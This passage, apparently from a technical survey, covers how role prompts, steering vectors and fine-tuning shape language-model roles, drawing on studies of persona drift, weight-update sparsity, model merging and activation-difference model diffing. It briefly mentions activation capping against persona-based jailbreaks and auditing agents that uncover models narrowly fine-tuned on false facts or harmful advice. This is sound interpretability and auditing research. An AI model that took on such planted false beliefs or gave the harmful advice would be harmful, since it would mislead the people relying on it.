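These are the same two models that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used, and Llama can be steered well, at least for traits. Varying the steering strength by token helped a lot when the intervention was confined to one layer. It helped much less when every layer had its own trained vector, perhaps because later layers can redistribute the effect to the right tokens. Prompts act at every layer through the KV cache, so it makes sense that steering at every layer comes closest to matching their effect. Nobody has yet tried the method on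 occupations or on roles such as critic. It did less well on formatting instructions, where prompting still outperformed it on two of the four models tested.

### The default assistant is also a role

Every role vector described so far depends on subtracting a default, and that default is itself a character. In its account of the research behind *The Assistant Axis*, Anthropic says that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training makes one of them, the Assistant, the main character.

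*The Assistant Axis* compares that character with others. The researchers prompted three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. In each role, the models answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers averaged the activations from the answers that fitted each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model.

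The first direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer, analyst and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. The default assistant's activations fell almost at the professional end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the fully played roles. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen without steering, but when steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience.

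This suggests that a prompted critic or debugger in a team of agents lies close to the default. The model can do the job while remaining an assistant, and probably does. Such a role would be harder to detect along this axis than a ghost or a pirate, and an agent that slips back into the default might look only slightly different from one that has kept its role.

Training does not firmly fix the model in the assistant role either. The drift described earlier, in conversations about therapy and philosophy, was movement along this axis. The researchers measured it in 100 simulated conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer. The drift therefore seems to be more a response to what the model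 has just read than a gradual weakening of the role, though a long conversation also shapes the user's later messages.

The researchers could also reverse the drift with a procedure they call activation capping. It changes an activation only when its component along the axis falls below a chosen minimum, and then raises the component to that minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the component is 3, the procedure adds 2 units along the axis. Applying it to several layers at once cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The assistant direction therefore has a causal effect on behavior, but the model can still drift from the assistant role even though training put that role in the weights.

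### Drift over many turns

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported the drift mentioned earlier, within eight rounds of conversation, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, drawn from a set of 100 that covered characters, languages, answer formats and facts to remember. For example, one copy might be told to reply only in French. At each round, they replaced the other copy's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program scored whether the reply was in French.

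In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, each copy followed its own instructions less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only infer from the other's messages. A critic that reads many pages of a coder's output is in a similar position.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention caused the drift. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would receive 10% of it when the conversation reached 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000, whether the user or the model wrote the text. In Llama 2 7B, the prompt's share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply between turns. Increasing attention to the prompt reduced the drift. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because strengthening the prompt's influence could reduce drift whatever the cause.

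Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested whether a role vector could prevent such a decline, since steering renews it at every token. They ran 18 conversations of 30 turns in each condition. These are the average role scores, out of 3:

| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Vector alone | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
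| Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the prompt and vector together started highest, fell faster than the prompt alone and ended level with it. On Llama, they declined at about the same rate as the prompt alone. The vector alone seemed to last slightly better on Qwen, but its rate of decline was not reliably different from the prompt's. On Llama, the vector alone declined more slowly, probably because it started low. With only 18 conversations per condition, the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

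Adding a vector afresh at each token did not stop roles from fading, so reduced attention to the prompt is probably not the only cause. The conversation itself may pull the model towards other behaviour. The prompted occupations also lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points in 30 turns, a much milder decline than in Llama 2, although the two studies used different measures.

Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured divergence in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and found that it settled around a stable level. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns shifted that level. If team roles behave the same way, a developer could avoid much of the drift by repeating the critic's instructions every few rounds, which would use some extra tokens.

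A fading signal inside a working agent is hard to interpret. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent to write a plan for a household task in a text-based simulation. They replayed its actions with and without the plan in the transcript and compared its hidden states just before each action. The difference, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

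The agent may still have remembered the plan. Its later messages contained reasoning based on the plan and stayed in both transcripts, so the model could infer some of the plan even from the transcript that omitted it. A role prompt's measured effect could shrink for the same reason, as the agent's replies begin to reflect the role. In a Qwen3 model that reasons at length, however, the difference grew over time.

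### Drift in agent teams

Two studies from November 2026 directly measured team roles, including planner, critic and executor. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, ran teams of ten agents and had a judge decide whether each turn fitted the agent's role. When all ten agents used the same model and had only role prompts, 72.6% of turns fitted in office workflows, 70.8% in general collaboration and 68.7% in software engineering. The figures were about 5 percentage points lower in teams of twelve agents built from at least five model families.

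Those numbers suggest that a critic fails to act like a critic in more than a quarter of its turns. But a single agent that did all the work scored 68.1%, 65.4% and 63.2% on the same measure, so splitting the work into prompted roles added only about 5 points. The scores are averages over whole conversations, so they do not show whether the agents kept to their roles at first and slipped later. Software engineering had the lowest score of the three, which makes it less likely that coding keeps prompted roles stable. Coding may keep the default assistant stable without keeping a critic to its narrower duties.

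Maliha and colleagues argue that agents drift into one another's jobs. For example, a verifier starts planning, or an executor makes unapproved changes. In a pilot sample, turns that departed further from the agent's own role also overlapped more with other roles (correlation 0.76). Part of this correlation may come from the measurement, because behaviour that fits another role but not the agent's own raises both scores. They correct drift without changing the model. A controller checks each message against a written contract for the role and has the message rewritten if it breaks the contract. This raised role consistency to about 90% and the share of software issues solved from 31.8% to 42.3%.

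Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Drift No More*, looked for drift in agents' hidden states. They ran 200 conversations among ten copies of Qwen3-8B and had a judge label 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted. They then passed descriptions of the task, the agent's role and the current state of the work through the model to get a small set of directions for each. The agent's hidden state had a cosine of about 0.80 with each of the three sets in coherent turns and about 0.43 in drifted turns. A drifting agent therefore seems to lose track of its role, its task and the state of the work together, so a detector based only on the role would have trouble distinguishing loss of the role from loss of the other two.

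The steering results support the same conclusion. The method amplifies the part of the hidden state that already lies along the chosen directions, by at most 15%, rather than adding a fixed vector. On questions about long group conversations, a twelve-agent team scored 52.1% without amplification and 54.1% when the task, role and state directions were amplified together. Amplifying the role directions alone lowered the score to 47.6%. Strengthening an agent's role can thus make the team perform worse, at least if nothing also keeps the agent focused on the task.

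A model can also follow a prompted role too closely. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that put their role's objective above the team's goal. It gives a similar example of a single agent that keeps searching the same topic after it has found the key information. A judge that checks only whether a search agent is searching would score all of those turns as consistent with the role.

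## What training for a role changes in the weights

Unlike prompts and role vectors, training changes a model's weights. The simplest way to measure the change is to count how many weights differ before and after training. Researchers have mostly done this with models trained for mathematics, code or chat, though one group included a planner and a software-engineering agent.

### What SFT and RL do to a weight

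Both methods rely on the same calculation. For a given text y, the computer works out a gradient, g(y), which gives the effect of a small increase in each weight on the text's log-probability. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of each step. In their simplest forms, the two updates are:

- SFT: Δw = η × g(y), where y is an example answer that someone supplied;
- RL: Δw = η × A × g(y), where y is the model's own answer and A is its reward minus the group average.

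For the four programs in the earlier example, which passed 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of their tests, A is 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Developers tend to use lower learning rates for RL than for SFT, which strongly affects the count.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL. They treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

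| Starting model | Algorithm | Learned from its own new outputs | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | Yes | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | No | 76.9% |
| Eurus 7B | PRIME | Yes | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | PPO | Yes | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | KTO | No | 81.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | No | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GRPO | Yes | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | No | 86.5% |
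| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | No | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | No | 96.0% |

SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The changes from RL were also spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. The exception was the normalization layers, which hardly changed.

Six of the ten models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, a method many people would not call RL. But the number of weights that change may depend less on whether the method counts as RL than on the text the model trains on. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to a model's own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. They concluded that a model changes few weights when it trains on text it was already likely to write.

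Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested that explanation by training small "student" models to match the token probabilities of larger "teachers". Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text made little difference to how many weights changed. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed practically unchanged, compared with 52% to 60% at 0.00005. They also looked up the learning rates used in the 2025 comparison and found that the median for the SFT models was ten times the median for the RL models.

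The learning rate explains only part of the difference. One of the SFT models in the 2025 comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was trained at half of Piskorz and colleagues' lower rate, yet only 6.8% of its weights stayed the same. Piskorz and colleagues trained their student models for just 150 steps, so the length of training probably matters too.

### How storage hides small changes

Most language models run on weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 evenly spaced values between consecutive powers of two. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that rounding removes any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

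Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000122 apart. A weight that starts on one of them needs to move half that distance before its stored value changes, which takes about 61 training steps if each adds 0.000001 in the same direction. The 1/256 rule gives about 78 steps, because it puts the threshold at 0.02 / 256, or about 0.00008. The rule is approximate because the real threshold lies between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight.

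The steps add up only if the training program keeps a more precise copy of each weight, usually in 32 bits, and rounds it when the model runs. If the program stored the weight only in bfloat16, it would round away every step, and the weight would still be unchanged after 78 steps. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training directly in bfloat16 needs larger learning rates to compensate.

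Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models on mathematics with RL. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values did not change, as the rule predicts. They used Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, here 0.000003. A step that small cannot change the stored value of any weight much larger than 0.0008, and about 95% to 98% of the weights in these models were above that size.

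That explains why a single step changes so little, but the 2025 comparison covered entire training runs. A weight that moved 0.000003 in the same direction at each of 400 steps would change by 0.0012, about 30 times the threshold for a weight of 0.01. If most weights still look unchanged at the end, their steps must have been much smaller than 0.000003 or largely cancelled each other out.

There is some evidence that successive RL updates cancel out. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL, so SFT steps kept pushing the weights in almost the same direction, while RL steps had no consistent direction. This would help SFT cross the rounding threshold even at the same learning rate as RL.

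Rounding also complicates the count. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000008 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged under a fixed tolerance of 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that detects any change in the stored value and found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, they counted 53.8% unchanged, while a later study with the fixed tolerance counted 77.4%. RL still changes fewer weights than SFT, but the original figures understate how many it changes.

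### The "off the principals" account

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the apparent sparsity of RL updates but does not cause it. Their training software keeps the optimizer's calculations in 32 bits, so small steps in a consistent direction should eventually show. They think something else decides where visible changes occur, and propose three stages:

1. RL keeps each new version of the model close to the last one in its output probabilities, which limits the size of a step.
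2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers the step away from the model's principal directions.
3. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so the remaining ones look sparse.

A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. The directions of the strongest parts are called the principal directions. Changing the weights along them tends to alter the model's behaviour sharply, so a training method that avoids sharp changes at each step should mostly move the weights in other directions.

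Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained with RL on different data. In one layer's query matrix, the sets of weights that changed had an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give 0.43. RL barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT rotated them much more, even in a pair of models with similar mathematics scores. When the researchers let RL change only the half of the weights most closely tied to the principal directions, the model learned more slowly than under any other restriction they tried.

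Zhu and colleagues also rewrote two layers of a model in a different basis, which changed the individual weights but left the model's output the same. After RL, the changed positions in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance. They see this as strong evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. But rewriting a layer also changes which of its weights are small, and small weights are the ones whose changes survive rounding, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of pretrained structure from the effect of rounding.

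The same pattern appeared in AgentFlow-Planner-7B, a planner trained with RL, and in a software-engineering agent. This is the closest available evidence on team roles, but there was no SFT-trained planner for comparison, so it is better evidence about RL than about planning.

The two accounts agree on much, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) combines them. In its account, training changes nearly every weight at 32-bit precision, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same because most of the steps are too small to change the rounded value. Miahi and Belilovsky can explain much of this from the size of the weights and the learning rate alone. Zhu and colleagues add a claim about the direction of the updates, which would still matter if the computer stored every weight exactly.

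The direction of an update depends on more than whether developers call the method SFT or RL. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared several methods that learn from fixed answers. The strongest directions of the SFT and GRPO updates were typically 18.5 degrees apart, while those of SFT and DPO were 54.6 degrees apart.

### Merging several specialists into one model

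If training each specialist changes only a few weights, combining the changes seems natural. A developer could train a planner and a coder from the same base, subtract the base weights w from each to get the updates a and b, and build one model with weights w + ½a + ½b without further training.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that this works badly for models trained with RL. They measured the cosine similarity between the updates in pairs of RL-trained models, layer by layer, and the updates were nearly orthogonal. Both models in each pair had trained on mathematics, so even specialists in the same subject had moved in unrelated directions.

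They then merged a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist, each with 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K and MATH are mathematics tests, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 58.60% | 52.84% | 32.92% | 28.80% |
| Coding specialist | 4.76% | 57.32% | 36.58% | 30.00% |
| Simple average of the two | 55.95% | 50.10% | 15.24% | 10.60% |
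| Wu and colleagues' method | 58.06% | 55.81% | 30.94% | 22.40% |

The averaged model scored less than half as high as either specialist on HumanEval. Wu and colleagues' method did much better. Where the two updates push a weight in opposite directions, the method keeps the update from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It then randomly drops some of the smaller changes that only one model made, and scales up the rest.

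Orthogonality explains part of the loss. If a and b are identical, averaging preserves the whole update, but if they are perpendicular, the merged model moves only half as far in each specialist's direction. When Wu and colleagues averaged two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models, the result scored 63.0% on MATH, below both specialists (72.5% and 80.1%) and the base model (71.5%). Smaller movements alone would be expected to produce a score between the base model's and the specialists', so the updates must also have interfered with each other. Even the new method reached only 70.8%, so on this test the merged model had lost everything that RL had added.

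Two SFT models merged far better. The averaged model scored 94.2% on GSM8K, although neither original had scored above 87%. But Wu and colleagues reported cosines only for RL pairs, so they did not show that orthogonality distinguishes good merges from bad ones. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, and *ISO* (2026) makes this point about directions within weight matrices.

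Nearly orthogonal updates can also work well together. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merged specialists trained with LoRA adapters, where the cosine similarities between their updates were only 0.06 to 0.10. The merged models all beat the base model and performed about as well as one trained on all the tasks together. SFT followed by RL is a standard way to build a good model, and *GRRR* (2026) found that the RL update is nearly orthogonal to the SFT update. But RL starts from the SFT weights and can adjust to them, whereas merging combines updates trained separately.

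*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) comes closest to studying a team, using agents trained with RL for coding, tool use and long-context memory. It also found existing merging methods poorly suited to RL updates, although Wu and colleagues describe these agents' updates as relatively dense. A developer who merges a planner, a coder and a critic should therefore test the result on all three jobs, even if training changed few weights in each specialist. Keeping three separate adapters avoids the problems of merging.

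### Why the count does not measure depth

The number of weights that change depends heavily on how developers train the model and how the computer stores the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with Adam and with plain gradient descent, the rule in the formulas above. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL with Adam changed 8.7% of the weights, while RL with plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%. The two resulting models averaged 69.5 and 70.0, respectively, on mathematics and science tests. Plain gradient descent lacks Adam's rescaling, so weights with small gradients change by tiny amounts that rounding hides.

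Changing a very small set of weights can be enough to teach a model a skill. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) estimated how strongly a model's output depended on each weight before training, then let reinforcement learning change only the most influential 0.1%. The model still improved 85% as much in mathematics as it did when every weight could change. The size of an update is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that most of the gain in reasoning came from a single component of the update, which accounted for less than half of the update's total magnitude.

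At the other extreme, Zhu and colleagues' change of basis altered the weights of whole matrices without affecting what the model wrote. Training that can change every weight may also pass on something superficial. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher model to reason in Spanish while it taught science questions to a student whose weights could all change. Under three of the four training methods, the student switched almost entirely to Spanish without being told to. A critic could pick up a harsh tone in the same way without getting better at finding faults.

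A specialist with many changed weights may be no better at its own job than one with fewer, and worse at other tasks. In Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments, one training objective produced students with 71% to 73% accuracy at both learning rates, though the higher rate changed several times as many weights. Across all the methods, the higher rate lowered scores on unrelated tests by 11 to 14 points, compared with at most 1.3 points at the lower rate.

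## Traces of training in a specialist's activations

Researchers can study what a specialist has learned by giving the same text to the model before and after training and comparing the activations. Counting changed weights reveals much less. This kind of model diffing can be as simple as subtracting one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the difference often reveals the subject of the training, even when the text is unrelated to it.

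### The Activation Difference Lens

Suppose a developer has trained a model on documents about baking cakes. In the Activation Difference Lens, the original model and the trained one both read the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions, the researchers take the residual stream at the middle layer, subtract the original model's activation from the trained model's, and average over the texts:

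δ = average of [h(x; w + Δw) − h(x; w)].

Effects that depend on a particular text tend to average out, leaving a constant offset that the trained model adds regardless of the input.

To turn the offset into words, the researchers write a short prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", with a question mark at the end. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the offset and look at which tokens the model is most likely to write next. For a small Gemma model trained on false baking tips, these tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". The researchers also steer the model by adding the offset to its activations during ordinary conversations. When they asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started to write instructions for baking a cake.

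The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. None had been trained for an occupation or a team role, although giving hints in the guessing game comes close.

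An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out each model's training objective. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

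The agent identified the broad objective more than twice as often with the activation differences as with chat alone, using a tenth of the questions. Chat alone worked well only for the guessing-game models, whose replies openly discuss the game. The 91% overstates the agent's success, since an agent could score a 2 by naming cake baking without finding any of the false tips.

### Why a prompted role leaves no such difference

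Without a prompted role's text, both runs compute h(x; w), so the difference is zero at every layer and position. If the critic's instructions stay in front of the web text, a difference appears, but it is a kind of role vector and disappears when they are removed.

An investigator who has an agent's weights but not its prompt could therefore discover a narrowly trained role this way, but not a prompted one. The trace appeared whether the researchers trained a LoRA adapter or all the weights, and it was slightly stronger when they trained all the weights.

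### A sign of overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making words about cakes more likely, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the component of the trained model's activation along the offset with the original model's. For example, if the component were 7 in the trained model and 2 in the original, they would set it to 2 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

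Removing the offset made predictions on the training documents worse in all three models. On ordinary web text, it made predictions better in the Qwen and Llama models. In the Gemma model, it made them slightly worse, but by about as much as in a control experiment. The offset therefore helps on the training data and, in two of the three models, hurts on ordinary web text, as one would expect from overfitting.

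The trace also weakened when the training data became more varied. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact greatly reduced it, and with 40,000 web texts the agent never averaged a grade above 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chats into the training of the models that gave bad advice, however, the traces weakened but the harmful behaviour largely persisted.

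Chat training leaves even less of a trace. The researchers found no clear sign of it in three models, even though it turns a base model into an assistant, arguably the most thoroughly trained role that most models have. This is probably because chat data covers so many subjects that a constant offset has little to encode. A critic trained on reviews of many kinds of program might also be excellent and leave almost no trace, while an obvious trace might come from a useless critic whose thousands of training reviews all made the same complaint.

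### Specialists that lean on their field

In *The Illusion of Expertise*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to image question-answering models trained on biomedical, food or satellite pictures. These models resemble occupational specialists more than the cake bakers do. The offset, measured relative to the size of the activations, averaged 0.265 with the correct image and 0.285 with a blank one. The specialists' activations are therefore shifted towards their field even when the image is blank.

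On a general test of image understanding, the original model scored 55.0% and the biomedical specialist 34.7%. Subtracting 60% of the offset at eight layers raised the specialist's score to 45.7%, recovering 54% of the loss. Subtracting the full offset lowered the score to 24.8%. Random directions of the same size gave average scores of up to 38.6%, but one random run reached 46.7%, so the 54% is a rough estimate.

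Zeng and colleagues also trained their own biomedical specialists, with and without a penalty on the offset. In one comparison, the penalty cut the offset by more than half, from 85.7 to 40.1, while the loss on biomedical answers barely changed, from 1.470 to 1.480. Much of the offset was therefore unnecessary for answering biomedical questions. The specialist trained without the penalty scored 55.5% on the general test, as high as the original model, so a large offset doesn't always come with a loss of general ability.

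Mixing in general image questions, one for each biomedical question, shrank the trace by only 5%. Minder and colleagues found only faint traces in what appear to be the same three published specialists, but they measured whether the offset produced words about the training subject, while Zeng and colleagues measured its size. Part of a large offset may encode something general, such as the format of an answer about an image. Adding more image questions would not remove that part.

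### Crosscoders

An average offset can miss a concept that is active only occasionally, such as one that responds when a program fails to check its input. It can also miss changes that leave the average alone, as a rotation of the direction that represents truth might. A *crosscoder* looks for individual concepts instead. It learns one dictionary for both models, in which each concept has a direction in the original model and another in the trained one. For each token, it approximates the two activations as

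h_original ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

h_trained ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are the same in both lines, and most are zero for any one token. Researchers compare the lengths of each concept's two directions. If a₁ and b₁ both have length 1, the models share the concept. If a₁ has length 0 and b₁ has length 1, training appears to have created the concept.

According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), the penalty that early crosscoders used to keep most strengths at zero could make a concept shared by both models look new. Keeping only the strongest concepts during training instead greatly reduced the problem in a comparison of Gemma's base and chat models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning.

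*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) models the change in what the MLPs compute instead of comparing lengths, so every feature it finds corresponds to a change made by training. But its method can compare a model only with a fine-tuned version of itself, while crosscoders can also compare models of different sizes and designs.

### Steering a base model to imitate a trained one

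To test whether a difference between a specialist and its base model causes the specialist's performance, researchers can introduce that difference into the base. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) does this by copying some of the specialist's activations. When training has changed only a few components, copying their activations reproduces the specialist. Ordinary training usually changes more of the model, so copying a few activations only approximates the specialist.

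Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, left the writing to the base model. They studied nine pairs of a base model and a "thinking" model, which had trained to reason at length before answering. Their method has three parts:

1. They sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by their activations. The categories correspond to steps such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.
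2. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. It had to make the base model more likely to write the thinking model's next token at places where the two models disagreed.
3. The base model then solved new problems while the thinking model read along. Wherever their preferred next tokens differed, the thinking model's activations selected a category, and the researchers added that category's vector to the base model. A small network set the strength.

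The measure of success was the share of the gap between the two models that the steered base model closed. Three of the thinking models started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and gained about the same amount from training, so they make the fairest comparison. These are their scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Thinking model | Training | Base | Steered base | Thinking model | Gap closed |
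|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | SFT on another model's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four RL models and about 8% for the four SFT models. The paper gives 11% for the SFT models, which matches the average when QwQ is included. The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs.

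Both the category and the direction mattered. In two RL pairs where the full method closed about 77% of the gap, choosing categories at random closed only 20% to 28%, and steering in random directions made the base model worse than no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning teaches new steps.

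The claim about RL is better supported than the one about SFT, because the steered base model carried out the steps itself and a dozen vectors could hardly contain the answers. A low score for SFT might mean that the model learned new steps, or only that the researchers failed to find good vectors, as they acknowledge.

Even for RL, the base model did not reason well on its own. The trained model ran throughout and determined when to steer it. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap in the larger of the two pairs, and in the smaller pair it left the model slightly worse than its base. Knowing when to check something is a large part of the skill, so a good critic must recognize when to test a program's inputs as well as be able to test them.

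### New ability or better use of an old one

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) guided a base model with tokens from its RL-trained version instead of steering vectors. On 120 competition problems, the base model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 10.0% and the RL-trained version 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Each replaced token also affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so a small share of tokens can redirect the whole solution.

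The opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of an answer can bring a base model close to its RL-trained version. Either opening works much like a very short role prompt.

Imitating the RL model's habits was less successful. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain headings, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings, pauses or similar signs of reflection. These results are compatible with RL teaching timing, but useful decisions evidently also occur outside visible moments of reflection.

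Another approach is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), RL raised single-attempt accuracy on 250 harder problems, but with 256 attempts per problem the trained model solved almost the same share as the base model.

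These results suggest that RL mostly made existing solutions more likely, but that can still be very valuable. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If RL raises the 1% to 50%, the chance of success within 256 attempts only rises from 92% to almost 100%, but an agent that gets one attempt becomes far more useful.

Both studies also found that adding a direction to the base model's activations was much less effective than RL. In *Steepest Paths First*, the RL model scored 15.5 percentage points higher than the best steered base model, with answers of similar length. This fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that a constant vector is a poor substitute for an effect that varies from token to token.

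RL sometimes produces solutions that the base model practically never finds. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar so that the researchers knew exactly which rules the model had seen. On the hardest problems, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the RL model succeeded within 16. RL had strengthened simple steps that the base model already performed, but unreliably, and combined them into procedures that made these problems solvable in practice.

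The range of strategies a model has before RL also matters. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only forward reasoning from SFT levelled off at about 60% on harder problems, and models that had learned only backward reasoning levelled off at about 50%. A model that had learned both reached at least 95% after RL, because it could choose the better strategy for each problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a stronger model's outputs can widen the set of problems a model solves, while RL may add new behaviour mainly near the limit of what the model can already do.

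Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and artificial puzzles. A developer could run the many-attempts test on a critic by having the prompted base model review the same faulty program 64 times. The test would have to count only reviews that identify the fault, because a model that approves or rejects at random will almost certainly reject the program at least once.

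## Planners, critics and coders: what training adds inside

Some researchers have trained models as planners, critics and coders, which are much closer to the roles in a software team than characters or occupations are. Most measured only how well the model did its job. The few who examined the model's internals usually did so without comparing it with the original model, so they learned what a specialist represents but not whether training added it.

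### Planners

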